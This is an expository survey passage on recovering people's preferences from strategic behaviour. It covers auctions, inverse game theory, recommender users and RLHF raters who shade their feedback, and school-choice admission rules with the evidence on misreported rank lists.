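Researchers can directly check estimates of bidders' values in laboratory auctions, where the experimenter assigns the values, but not in real auctions, where nobody sees them. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, used laboratory data to compare four models of bidding, including one with risk aversion and one with noisy choices. A slightly modified version of the formula, which allowed bidders to differ, gave reasonable estimates of the assigned values. This is encouraging evidence for a method that many researchers had rejected because it assumes such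 rational bidders.

### Inverse game theory

An auction is one example of a game, a situation in which each person's result depends on what the others do as well as on her own act. Inverse game theory starts from the acts people took in a game and looks for utilities that would make those acts sensible. The basic requirement is that nobody could have done better by acting differently while the others did what they did:

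Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative act a′

Here aᵢ is what player i did and a₋ᵢ is what everyone else did.

Under this requirement, an application shows only that the applicant likes that college at least as much as any other option she could have got. Suppose Ana and Ben can each apply to one college, either the elite one or the local one. Each college has one place and would choose Ben over Ana. Ben applies to the elite college and Ana to the local one, and both get in. Ben could have got the local place, so his application shows that he likes the elite college at least as much. Ana could not have got the elite place because Ben applied for it, so her application shows only that she likes the local college at least as much as no college. An observer who ignores Ben would conclude, without evidence, that Ana prefers the local college to the elite one.

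Even when every act rules out some utilities, a large set always remains. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that if every outcome is worth zero to every player, then any behaviour satisfies the requirement, because nobody can gain by changing her act. Ana and Ben's applications are therefore fully consistent with both of them being indifferent to every outcome.

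Even if the observer rules out total indifference, two other ambiguities remain. The scale of a person's utilities is unknown, since doubling them all leaves her best act the same. Her choices also don't reveal how she feels about things her own act cannot affect. Ana may be delighted or resentful that Ben is going to the elite college, but the feeling changes her utility by the same amount whichever college she applies to. It therefore cannot influence her application, and no record of equilibrium play will show it. If a planner using the inferred utilities to decide on Ana's behalf moves Ben to another college, she may care a great deal, but her choices give no evidence of whether she would welcome the move or object to it.

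To narrow the set of solutions, researchers usually assume that utility depends in a known way on a few features, such as a college's distance and its results, and estimate only the weight on each. Requiring the weights to be positive and add up to 1 rules out total indifference and fixes the scale. Variation in circumstances also helps, because if Ben drops out in some years, Ana's applications in those years show which college she prefers.

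Goktas and colleagues treat the search as a contest between two programs. One chooses weights that make the observed behaviour look rational, and the other looks for changes in action that would have increased a player's utility under those weights. They prove that, for a large class of games, this method finds a solution in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It also predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. Good forecasts are useful, but they are weaker evidence that the utilities are right, since different utilities can produce the same behaviour.

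### How noise can help

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, showed that some kinds of mistakes make it easier to infer what people want. They studied games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. If the follower always picks his best option, his choices do not show how much worse the others are. But a follower who fits the noisy-choice model sometimes picks a worse option, and how often he does so shows how much worse it is.

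In experiments with people, researchers have estimated the constant β at around 7.6 when utilities run from 0 to 1. At that value, a follower choosing between options worth 1 and 0.9 picks the worse one 32 percent of the time. If the worse option is worth only 0.5, he picks it 2 percent of the time. A perfect chooser would never pick it. Wu and colleagues assume that the leader knows β. Otherwise, the leader couldn't tell a follower who chooses carefully between similar options from one who chooses carelessly between very different ones.

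The observer must also decide what kind of equilibrium people are playing. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares estimators for simple encounters, such as two drivers meeting at an unmarked junction. One estimator assumes that a shared signal coordinates the drivers. Another assumes that each driver responds, with some noise, to what the other did last time. With a shared signal, utilities affect the predictions only through two ratios, one for each driver, so only those ratios can be learned from the data.

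Noise seriously damages the results of methods designed for noise-free data. A common approach measures the slope of each player's utility at the act she took to check whether her utility peaks there, but small errors in the recorded acts can distort the result. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) proposes instead measuring the most each player could have added to her utility by changing only her own act. The suboptimality loss is the sum of these gains over all players, averaged over the observations, and the method looks for the utilities that minimize it.

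In the college example, if Ben's utility is 1 for the elite college and 2 for the local one, he could have gained 1 by switching, so the loss is 1. If the two utilities are swapped, the loss is zero. The loss is also zero if every outcome has a utility of zero, so the method still needs a rule that fixes the scale.

Feik and colleagues prove that their loss has a lower limit,

loss ≥ (μ − L/2) · (prediction error)

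where the prediction error is the squared distance between what people did and the nearest equilibrium under the estimated utilities. The number μ measures how strongly the game as a whole pulls play towards a single equilibrium, and L limits how sharply each player's utility can curve as she changes her own act. If μ is greater than L/2, driving the loss to zero also drives the prediction error to zero. If it is smaller, the theorem guarantees nothing.

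Feik and colleagues tested the method on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms decided how much to sell in seven markets. With almost perfect data, both the slope method and the new one predicted new equilibria well. Once the errors in the data exceeded about 5 percent of the size of the firms' decisions, the slope method's predictions became much worse, while the new method's declined gradually. When the data were very noisy, more data made the slope method's predictions even worse. The researchers think it was reducing its apparent errors by flattening the estimated utilities, which moves them towards the useless solution in which nobody cares about anything. The new method has no advantage when utility changes linearly with a player's own action, because the two measures are then identical. The researchers also note that a method can predict perfectly and still wrongly estimate what the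 players want.

### Paying players to reveal their utilities

An observer who can change the game can get more information from it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who watches a game over many rounds and can pay the players for particular acts. The players need not be in equilibrium, but they must learn from experience well enough that, in the long run, they do about as well on average as if they had always chosen the best single act.

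A player who learns may not switch to the less popular act as soon as the extra payment for it equals the difference in utility. Payments from earlier rounds still influence the player's choices, and the player may take a while to respond to a change. Raising the payment until the player switches therefore fails to measure the difference in utility for such players.

Zhang and colleagues instead have the principal work against the player. After each round, the principal lowers the payment for the acts the player has been choosing and raises it for the others, keeping the total constant. On average, the payments settle where all acts are equally attractive to the player. Suppose one act is worth 0.8 to the player and another 0.3, and the two payments add up to 2. The payments then settle at 0.75 and 1.25, which makes each act worth 1.55 in total. The payments differ by 0.5, the same amount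 as the utilities.

With several players, the principal privately tells all but one of them what to do, pays them enough to comply, and learns the remaining player's utilities. By repeating this for every player and every combination of acts, the principal learns the whole game, except for the feelings about other people's acts that no choice can reveal. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of combinations and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of players, from 1,024 for ten players with two acts each to more than a million for 20.

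The guarantee is a theorem about idealised players, for whom payments add directly to utility. It fits firms in a market better than students choosing colleges. The broader lesson is that passive observation is part of the difficulty, since a record of past play may not contain enough information to determine what the players want.

### Users who train their recommender

So far, the observer has been outside the game. A recommender system or chatbot that learns from people is part of the game, because what people show it affects what it does for them later. People may therefore shade their behaviour when they use the system.

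Researchers disagree about how common shading is. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users pick whatever they like best at the moment, apart from random noise. By contrast, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants behaved differently depending on what the researchers told them about how a music recommender worked and whether it would personalise their recommendations. Even older participants did this, though one might expect them to be less aware of such systems. Some participants said they wanted to help the algorithm, and others to hide information from it. Participants had just read about the algorithm, so they may have thought about it more than they would at home, but the result shows that ordinary users can shade and know roughly how.

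Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it takes for such users to get what they want. In his model, a user decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. The platform tries to keep her there as long as possible. It knows how each type of user behaves and updates its beliefs about her type after each response.

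One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer's music keeps her listening for 30 minutes and is worth 9 to her, while calm music keeps her listening for 15 minutes and is worth 10. If she always accepts both, the platform earns more from the singer and will keep offering those songs. To change that, she must turn the singer down more than half the time, so that the singer's average listening time falls below 15 minutes.

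If enough users share her aim, their refusals are enough to make the platform start with calm music, and she gives up nothing. Otherwise she has to turn down the singer when the platform offers it, losing 9 now for the sake of 10 on later occasions. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Measured in interactions, her horizon must exceed

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is her reward from the better item and r(a) her reward from the tempting one. Here the threshold is 10/(10 − 9) = 10 interactions. If the singer's music were worth only 6 to her, it would be 2.5. The burden is therefore heaviest when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one.

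Two users who want the same things can make opposite choices. One who looks 12 interactions ahead refuses the singer every time, and one who looks eight ahead accepts every time. A learner that assumes choices directly reveal preferences will wrongly infer that the first user gets nothing from the singer and that the second prefers the singer to calm music, because she listens to the singer for twice as long.

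A small button that costs the user some effort and brings her no direct benefit can help. Pressing it tells the platform what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse every song to make the point. The threshold falls to

[r(b) − (q · r(a) − c)] / (r(b) − r(a))

where c is the cost of pressing the button and q is the listening time for the better item divided by that for the tempting one. With q = 0.5 and c = 0.5, it drops from 10 interactions to 6. The button has to cost something in this model, but the less it costs, the more it helps.

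This simple model assumes that users know their own rewards and that the platform knows their strategies, and its formulas apply to a choice between two kinds of content. Shirali gives no estimate of how far ahead real users look, so the size of the burden in practice is unknown.

### Raters who want to influence the result

Annotators who compare chatbot answers can shade too, if they care how the chatbot turns out. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) notes that annotators who know how a developer combines their judgements may give false ones to pull the result towards their own preferences. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on such judgements.)

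Suppose three raters say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 1, and their honest answers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer takes the average, the result is 0.4. The third rater can move the average to 0.53, much closer to the 0.6 she wants, by answering 1.0 instead. If the developer takes the median, the result is 0.4 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

Some researchers try to encourage honest feedback by adjusting each rater's influence over time. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) shows that plain averaging leaves an error that persists however long training continues. Its alternative gives more weight to raters whose feedback has proved accurate, which makes honest reporting their best strategy. The total error then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so running 100 times as many rounds reduces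 the average error per round to a tenth. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) obtains the same rate for crowdsourced workers. Measuring accuracy requires something to compare the feedback with, which is easier to find for questions of fact than for matters of taste.

Payments are another possibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. These schemes can reward honesty even when nobody can check the answers directly.

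Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider payments often impractical, and in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* they ask what a developer can achieve without them. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The goal is to maximise the raters' average utility from the trained system. They show that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof, and that under one of them a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees strongly with all the others claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which gives her enough influence to ruin the outcome for the rest.

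Complete protection against strategic raters can greatly reduce utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof adapts a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly when the other nine raters want something else, and the second when everyone wants a third option.

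The limit applies when the problem is unrestricted. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that a developer can adjust each relevant feature of the system's behaviour independently, for instance by making a chatbot more formal without making it more cautious. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

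This method is only approximately strategyproof. With d features and n comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by misreporting scales with √(d/n). This gain also depends on how well her comparisons cover everything the system might do, because a false report could push the system towards any kind of behaviour. The guarantees assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

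Honesty still has a price under this method, and it appears in the limit on how far the result can fall short of the best average utility. Leaving aside constants and how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour, that limit is roughly

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

The first term arises because the median can differ from the average, and it shrinks as more raters join. The second comes from errors in estimating each rater's weights, and taking the median multiplies it by k, even if all the raters want the same thing. A developer who doubles the number of raters to reduce the first term must therefore collect four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second from growing.

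## Recovering preferences from school applications

School admissions are unusually good for studying strategic shading. Many cities and countries assign places with a central computer program, so researchers can see both the rank-order list each applicant submitted (her chosen schools, in order) and the rules that decided who got in. They cannot see what she wanted, and how closely her list matches it depends partly on those rules.

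### Two admission rules

Under both of the main rules, each student submits a rank-order list of schools. Each school has a fixed number of places and a priority order of students, which usually comes from public policy. For example, a district may put siblings of current students and children who live nearby first, and break ties by lottery.

*Immediate acceptance*, also known as the Boston mechanism, works in rounds:

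1. Each school considers only the students who ranked it first. It admits them in order of priority until it runs out of places or applicants, and these admissions are final.
2. Each school with places left considers the remaining students who ranked it second, and admits them in the same way.
3. The program moves on to third choices, and so on, until every student has a place or has reached the end of her list.

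*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, makes every admission provisional until the end:

1. Each student applies to her first choice. Each school holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student applies to the next school on her list. The school compares its new applicants with the students it is holding, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others, who may include students it held before.
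3. This continues until no school rejects anyone. The provisional places then become final.

Suppose schools a, b and c have one place each. Carla and Dev both like a best, then b, then c. Eva likes b best, then a, then c. School a gives priority to Dev, then Carla, then Eva. School b gives priority to Carla, then Eva, then Dev. All three students submit their true rankings.

Under immediate acceptance, school a takes Dev and school b takes Eva in the first round. Carla has a higher priority than Eva at b, but b is already full when her second choice is considered, so she ends up at c. She would have got into b if she had ranked it first. Under deferred acceptance, a rejects Carla, she applies to b, and b drops Eva to make room for her. Eva then applies to a, which keeps Dev, so she goes to c. Carla can therefore rank a first and still get into b.

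The second result is stable, meaning everyone gets the best option that would have accepted them. The first is unstable because b would have accepted Carla ahead of Eva.

Under deferred acceptance, students can safely rank schools in their true order of preference because schools consider only a student's priority, not how high she ranked them. Applying to a long shot and being rejected doesn't hurt her chances at the next school. No false list can get her a better place, so the rule is strategyproof for students.

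This guarantee holds only if students can rank every school without expense or effort. Che and colleagues report that students in Paris may list at most eight high schools, although most districts have between 10 and 17. A student who can list three schools, and likes a, b, c and d in that order, may leave out b if it is likely to reject her and list d as a safe option. The effort of ranking many schools can also lead students to leave some out. Even without these obstacles, a student loses nothing by leaving out a school that is certain to reject her, so her true list is not always the only best one.

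### Shading on a list

Suppose a student values school a at 10, school b at 7 and anything else at 0. Under immediate acceptance, she has a 0.3 chance of getting into a if she ranks it first, and a 0.9 chance of getting into b if she ranks that first. Both schools fill up in the first round. Ranking a first is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, and ranking b first is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. She therefore puts b first, although she prefers a. She would put a first only if her chance there rose above 0.63.

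If she had the same chances under deferred acceptance, and they didn't depend on each other or on her ranking, she would do better to rank the schools in her true order. Ranking a first would be worth 3 + 0.7 × 6.3 = 7.41, and ranking b first would be worth 6.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6.

A learner that treats her list as her true ranking will infer her preference correctly under deferred acceptance but incorrectly under immediate acceptance. Some cities have openly encouraged families to rank schools strategically. The placement centre in Minneapolis advised parents to name a true favourite first and "realistic" schools after it. A newspaper in St. Petersburg, Florida, warned families that with their first choice, "if you aim too high you might miss."

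Both pieces of advice appear in an experiment that compared the two rules. In *School choice*, Chen and Sönmez (2006) gave participants preferences by paying them different amounts for places at different schools. In each session, 36 people competed for 36 places at seven schools. Each person saw only her own payments and submitted one list, without practice. In one version, most people wanted the same two schools. In the other, the payments were random, so there was less competition for any one school.

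| Share who reported truthfully | Immediate acceptance | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Most people want the same schools | 13.9% | 72.2% |
| Random preferences | 27.8% | 55.6% |

Participants counted as truthful under deferred acceptance if they reported their true order down to their local school, where they were sure of a place, whereas under immediate acceptance their whole list usually had to match their true order. But the gap in truthful reporting between the two rules is large, and most later experiments also found less truthful reporting under immediate acceptance.

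Under that rule, 70.8 percent of participants got the school they listed first, but only 28.5 percent got the school they liked best. An evaluation of public schools in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which used a variant of the rule, reported that 75 percent of new pupils got their first choice. Such figures may reflect how well families predicted their chances rather than how satisfied they were.

### How often real applicants misreport

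Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot assign preferences, so they look for misreporting in other ways. The table shows findings from six systems based on deferred acceptance.

| Setting | Evidence of misreporting |
|---|---|
| Mexico City high schools | 20% of students who named a selective school as their favourite did not list it first |
| Chilean colleges | 40% of students did not apply to their preferred college and major |
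| Danish colleges | 20% of applicants would change their list if they could get in anywhere, and 60% of these had left out their favourite |
| Israeli graduate programmes in psychology | 19% of applicants left out a funded place or ranked it below an unfunded one in the same programme |
| Hungarian colleges | 17% of applicants ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one |
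| US medical residencies | 17% of applicants admitted misreporting their preferences |

*College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* (Larroucau, Rios and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the 40 percent figure for Chile. Che and colleagues collect the other figures. Limits on list length explain little of this behaviour. In Mexico City, fewer than 3 percent of the students who had not put their favourite first used all 20 spaces, and in Denmark only 2 percent of applicants used all eight.

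The percentages measure different things, so they are not comparable. In Mexico City, Chile and Denmark, researchers compared applications with what students said they wanted. Some of these students left out a school that was certain to reject them, which is not a mistake.

In Israel and Hungary, researchers could detect misreported preferences without asking the applicants. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2016) explains that some Israeli institutions offer places in the same programme with and without funding. Almost everyone should prefer the funded place, so an applicant who ranks the unfunded place higher is probably not reporting her true preference. A wealthy applicant may not care much about the money, though, and in Hungary richer applicants were more likely to pass up the chance of a scholarship.

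Most of these misreports did not affect where students went. In Hungary, 4 percent of the applicants who had reversed the order would have received a different place by correcting it. In Chile, about 10 percent of the students who had left out their preferred programme would have gained by listing it. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) measured this in the laboratory by replacing each untruthful list with the true one and running the assignment again. This changed the participant's place in about 9 percent of cases under deferred acceptance and almost two thirds under immediate acceptance.

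A misreport that doesn't hurt the applicant can still mislead an observer. She loses nothing by leaving out a school she likes if it would have rejected her, but an observer who takes the omission as dislike will be wrong about her preferences.

### Why applicants misreport under a safe rule

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested 1,714 American medical students shortly after they had ranked hospital training programmes (residencies) for the national match. Each student ranked five invented programmes, which paid between $7.50 and $50 in gift cards, under the same rule as the real match. Every student's best strategy was to rank the programmes by payment, but 23 percent didn't. Of those who didn't, about 65 percent changed the order, 28 percent left programmes out, and 7 percent did both.

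Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave each student a random test score that affected her chances. In the second-lowest tenth of scores, 28.6 percent misreported their preferences, compared with 14.0 percent in the second-highest tenth. Because the scores were random, the difference suggests that a weak position itself leads people to misreport. Students who did better on a reasoning test misreported less. So did those who had received advice from the match's official website, although they may have differed from the others in other ways. Advice from fellow students made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for other factors.

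Some applicants misunderstand the rule. Those who think deferred acceptance works like immediate acceptance will want to rank an attainable school first. Medical students who expected to get their top choice in the real match were slightly less likely to report truthfully in the experiment (75.1 percent versus 80.1 percent). Some may have expected to get it because they had deliberately ranked an attainable programme first.

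Other applicants misjudge their chances. In Denmark, *Why Do Students Lie and Should We Worry?* (Chrisander and Bjerre-Nielsen, 2023) found that applicants left out programmes largely because they were pessimistic about getting in. Errors in these beliefs also largely explained which omissions led an applicant to miss out on a place. Optimism can also hurt applicants. Those applying to Chilean schools often overestimate their chances, so they stop looking too soon and submit lists that are too short. In an experiment with Chilean college applicants, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) found that personalised information about admission chances and programmes raised the chance of a place by 44 percent among applicants who previously had no place.

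An applicant who understands the rule and her chances may still leave out her favourite school because she dreads rejection. Suppose she values a at 10 and b at 7, is certain of b, and has a probability p of getting into a. Rejection by a would feel as bad as losing r units of value. Under deferred acceptance, listing a above b is worth

p · 10 + (1 − p) · (7 − r)

which exceeds the certain 7 from listing b alone only if

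r < 3p / (1 − p)

If her chance of getting into a is 0.3, she leaves it out only if her dread of rejection exceeds about 1.3. If her chance is 0.05, a dread of 0.16 is enough. Even a slight dislike of rejection can therefore lead applicants to leave out schools that are unlikely to admit them.

Whether the student's dread of rejection distorts the evidence depends on what the observer is trying to learn. She would accept a place at school a if offered one, so the dread is a distortion when the observer wants to know which school would suit her. But an adviser deciding whether to apply on her behalf should count avoiding rejection as one of her wants, because she would feel the rejection.

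Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that misreporting can be rational for people who enjoy looking forward to a likely success or fear disappointment, because deferred acceptance is not strategyproof for them. The researchers tested this explanation by asking a random half of the students where they expected to match and reminding them of their answer as they made their lists. The reminder had no clear effect. But failing to win a gift card from an invented hospital is much less painful than a real rejection, so the experiment is weak evidence that fear of disappointment doesn't affect real applications.

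### What different methods infer from the same student

To recover preferences from applications, researchers have to assume something about how students make their lists. Different assumptions can lead to different conclusions about the same student.

Suppose four schools, a, b, c and d, rank applicants by the same exam score. A school's cutoff is the lowest score it admits, and the cutoffs are 0.2 for a, 0.4 for b, 0.6 for c and 0.8 for d. A student with a score of 0.7 meets the cutoffs of a, b and c, so these are her feasible schools. She likes d best, followed by b, c and a. She knows that d will reject her and b will accept her, so she lists b first and a second, as a backup she does not expect to need, and gets into b.

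| Method | Assumption | What researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful ranking | She listed her favourite schools in order | b over a, and a over c and d |
| Optimal portfolio | Her list was the best bet given her beliefs | b over a and c, and over d if she thought she had a chance there |
| Stability | She got her favourite feasible school | b over a and c |
| Undominated strategies | She put the schools she listed in their true order | b over a |

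Truthful ranking wrongly puts d below b here, although d is her favourite, and c below a, although she prefers c. The other methods avoid these mistakes, provided that the researchers using the portfolio method know she thought she had no chance at d.

**Truthful ranking.** This method applies the noisy-choice formula repeatedly. The student first picks her favourite from all the schools, then her favourite from those that remain, until she reaches the end of her list. With β set to 1, the probability that she lists b and then a is

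P(b, a) = [exp(U(b)) / (exp(U(a)) + exp(U(b)) + exp(U(c)) + exp(U(d)))] × [exp(U(a)) / (exp(U(a)) + exp(U(c)) + exp(U(d)))]

If b has a utility of 2, a of 1, and c and d of 0, the probability that a student lists b first and a second is 0.61 × 0.58, or about 0.35. Researchers look for the utilities that make all the submitted lists most probable.

Treating a student's list as her true ranking of schools is simple and uses every position on the list. It also assumes that the list's length is unrelated to her preferences, which is doubtful if she stops adding schools once she feels sure of getting into one. Truthful ranking is most plausible where students can list as many schools as they like and cannot predict which ones will accept them.

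**Optimal portfolio.** Agarwal and Somaini developed this approach in 2018, Che and colleagues explain, and it works under both admission rules. It treats a list as a bet. The student chooses the list R that maximises

Σ L(j, R) · U(j)

where L(j, R) is the chance she thinks list R gives her of ending up at school j, and the sum runs over all schools. The method is a form of inverse game theory.

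In the example of shading under immediate acceptance, putting b first is the student's best choice only if 0.9 · U(b) is at least 0.3 · U(a). A researcher who sees b ranked first can therefore infer that b is worth at least a third as much to her as a, but not that she prefers b to a.

To estimate preferences, researchers first draw many random samples of applicants, with their lists and any lottery numbers, and run the admission rule on each sample to estimate the chances of admission to each school under every possible list. They then search for the utilities that give each applicant's submitted list the highest expected utility.

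The simplest model assumes that students know their true chances of admission. Others assume that students rely on last year's results or ignore their own priority, or that some choose their lists optimally while others rank schools by their true preferences. The calculations quickly become difficult because even ten schools allow almost 9.9 million possible lists. Researchers reduce the work by assuming, for example, that chances at different schools are independent or that students build their lists with simple rules of thumb.

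**Stability.** Fack, Grenet and He developed the theory of this approach in 2019 for systems in which students know their own scores. It ignores the lists and treats each student as if she had chosen freely among her feasible schools. For the student with a score of 0.7, the probability of her assignment to b is

P(b) = exp(U(b)) / (exp(U(a)) + exp(U(b)) + exp(U(c)))

School d does not appear in the formula because it was not open to her. Burgess and colleagues used a similar idea when they compared English families who could get into the same primary schools.

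The student does not have to report truthfully for this approach to work. She can leave out d, or put a and c in any order below b, without changing her assignment. In a large system, cutoffs are fairly predictable, so most students can find the best school that will take them and make sure they get into it. The approach can still fail if she has never heard of c, since researchers will conclude that she turned it down.

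The method also can't show how much she likes d. To estimate that, researchers usually look at students who scored above 0.8 and assume that students with lower scores have the same tastes, once recorded differences such as family background are accounted for. Li and Mourifié (2025), in *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems*, call this assumption fragile, especially for college admissions. A student with a low score may not want to struggle at a selective college, or she may badly want to attend one. Her assignment gives no evidence either way, so the estimate for her comes from students who had the choice.

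The **undominated strategies** method assumes only that students rank the schools they list in their true order of preference. Under deferred acceptance, a student can never do better by ranking the same schools in a false order, even if her list is limited in length. The method makes no assumption about the schools she left out.

Applications often give only a wide range for the share of students who prefer a to b. If 30 percent of students list a above b, 20 percent list b above a, and the rest do not list both, then between 30 and 80 percent prefer a. This range assumes that students who list both prefer the one they list higher, which is false for some people, such as the Hungarian applicants who put the programme without a scholarship first.

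Researchers can narrow the range by combining this method with stability. Aue, Klein and Ortega (2020) did so for Budapest in *What Happens when Separate and Unequal School Districts Merge?* The average student there lists only four schools, although the authorities encourage students to rank every school. Schools rank only their applicants, so the researchers had to estimate the schools' priorities as well as the students' preferences. They found that being able to apply across the whole city, rather than only in their own district, was worth as much to students on average as having a school five kilometres closer to home.

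Li and Mourifié also use both lists and assignments. They assume that a student ranks sensibly among the schools she thinks she might get into, and researchers need to know only some of those schools. Because this leaves some of her preferences unknown, their method predicts a range of results for a new policy. They applied it to Chile, where men tend to do better on entrance exams and women have higher school grades. Their results suggest that giving grades more weight could narrow the gender gap in admissions to science and engineering programmes.

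All these methods normally treat a student's tastes as fixed when she applies, but some families reverse their rankings after learning where their child has a place.

### Using lotteries to learn more

When a lottery breaks ties, students do not know which schools will accept them. They have a reason to rank carefully because a mistake could matter under some draws. Che and colleagues describe a 2023 method, called the transitive extension of preferences from stability, that uses this uncertainty. Researchers run the lottery many times, record which schools would have accepted a student each time, and assume that she preferred the school she got to the others. They then combine the results.

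Suppose a student lists c, then a, then d, and leaves out b. She will receive a lottery number between 0 and 1. Schools a and c admit students with high numbers first, while b and d start with low numbers. Three results are possible:

| Her lottery number | Schools that would accept her | Her place | What researchers infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | b and d | d | d over b |
| Between 0.2 and 0.7 | a and d | a | a over d |
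| Above 0.7 | a and c | c | c over a |

If her preferences are consistent, she likes c best, followed by a, d and b. Researchers can infer that she prefers c to d although no draw would let her choose between them. They can also rank b, which she did not list. They would have learned only one of the three comparisons from the one draw that took place.

The method relies on the student avoiding mistakes that could lose her a better place, and does not assume that her whole list is truthful. It ignores parts of the list that would not matter under any draw. If a draw is very unlikely, she may not have thought about it carefully, so the comparison it provides is less reliable.

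### Testing the assumptions

Researchers cannot tell from applications alone which assumption is right. Agarwal and Somaini proved that any list is the best choice for some set of utilities, provided the student has at least a small chance of getting into each school on it. Under immediate acceptance, a student who lists b first may be shading, or she may prefer b and know nothing about strategy, and researchers can always find utilities that fit either explanation. A student's list and assignment also cannot show whether truthful ranking or stability is the better assumption, since some set of utilities fits both.

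Researchers can make progress by also assuming that preferences follow a particular formula, such as one based on distance and test scores. Fack, Grenet and He then compare estimates from two methods, one that assumes students rank schools truthfully and one that assumes the assignment is stable. If students rank truthfully, the two estimates should differ only by chance. If they differ by more than that, and the assignment is stable, students did not rank truthfully. Using data from 15 Swedish school districts over several years, Andersson and colleagues (2024) rejected truthful ranking in 66 of 75 datasets. The test could also reject truthful ranking because the formula is wrong, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence of misreporting.

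Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers know the true preferences. Artemov, Che and He (2023) asked how well different methods predict assignments after a change in admissions policy. Predictions that assumed students would submit the same lists as before were wrong for 40 percent of students. When the researchers estimated preferences from stability and assumed students would report truthfully after the change, the predictions were wrong for fewer than 5 percent of students.

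The old lists fail because a harmless omission can become important under a new policy. A student who left out d because it would reject her will want to list it if its cutoff falls to 0.6. The theory behind the simulations allows many mistakes, but only those that do applicants very little harm. Estimates based on stability would be less accurate if students often made serious mistakes.

When students must consider their chances of admission in ranking schools, estimates of their preferences also depend on what they believe those chances are. Kapor and colleagues (2020) asked families in New Haven, Connecticut, about their chances under a rule similar to immediate acceptance. The families' answers were wrong by 37 percentage points on average, and many did not realise that ranking a school lower reduced their chance of getting in.

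These errors matter for choosing between the two admission rules. Immediate acceptance has the advantage that it can give places to the students who want them most. The student who values a at 10 and b at 7 puts b first. A student who values a at 10 but b at only 2 puts a first, because 0.3 × 10 = 3 is more than 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Under deferred acceptance, both would put a first, and a lottery might give the place to the student who cares less about it.

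But suppose the first student wrongly believes that she has a 0.7 chance at a. She puts a first because she expects an average of 7 instead of 6.3, but she actually gets an average of 3. A researcher who assumes that she knew her true chance of 0.3 will conclude that she values a more than three times as much as b. The researcher will mistake her error for an intense desire to attend a, and will judge the rule that allowed the error to be better than it is.

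When Kapor and colleagues assumed that families knew their true chances, replacing New Haven's rule with deferred acceptance appeared to make families worse off on average. When they instead used the beliefs families had reported, the change made families better off. De Haan and colleagues (2023) found the same reversal in Amsterdam after they allowed for families' strategic mistakes.

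## Dating and hiring markets, where both sides choose

Schools usually rank applicants by rules that public officials have written down, so researchers need to infer only the students' preferences. In dating and hiring, researchers need to infer the preferences of both sides. A marriage shows that two people accepted each other, and a hire shows that an employer made an offer and a worker took it, but neither shows whom either side would have chosen if everyone had been willing.

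The number of people on each side also affects what each person gets from a match. Suppose a man and a woman would together gain 10 by marrying instead of staying single, and they can divide that gain as they like. If nobody else is available, any division that leaves neither of them worse off than single is stable. *The Economics of the Family*, a textbook, notes that this is typical of small markets, where theory generally predicts who marries whom but not how they share the gain. Now add a second man exactly like the first. If the woman gets less than 10, the man left out can offer her slightly more, so she ends up with the whole gain, although nobody's preferences have changed.

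### The Choo and Siow model

*Who Marries Whom and Why* (Choo and Siow, 2006) shows how to estimate the gain from marriage using only counts of couples and single people. In the model, each man who marries transfers income to his wife, though the amount can be negative. This transfer, which researchers rarely observe, can stand for anything that spouses trade, such as housework.

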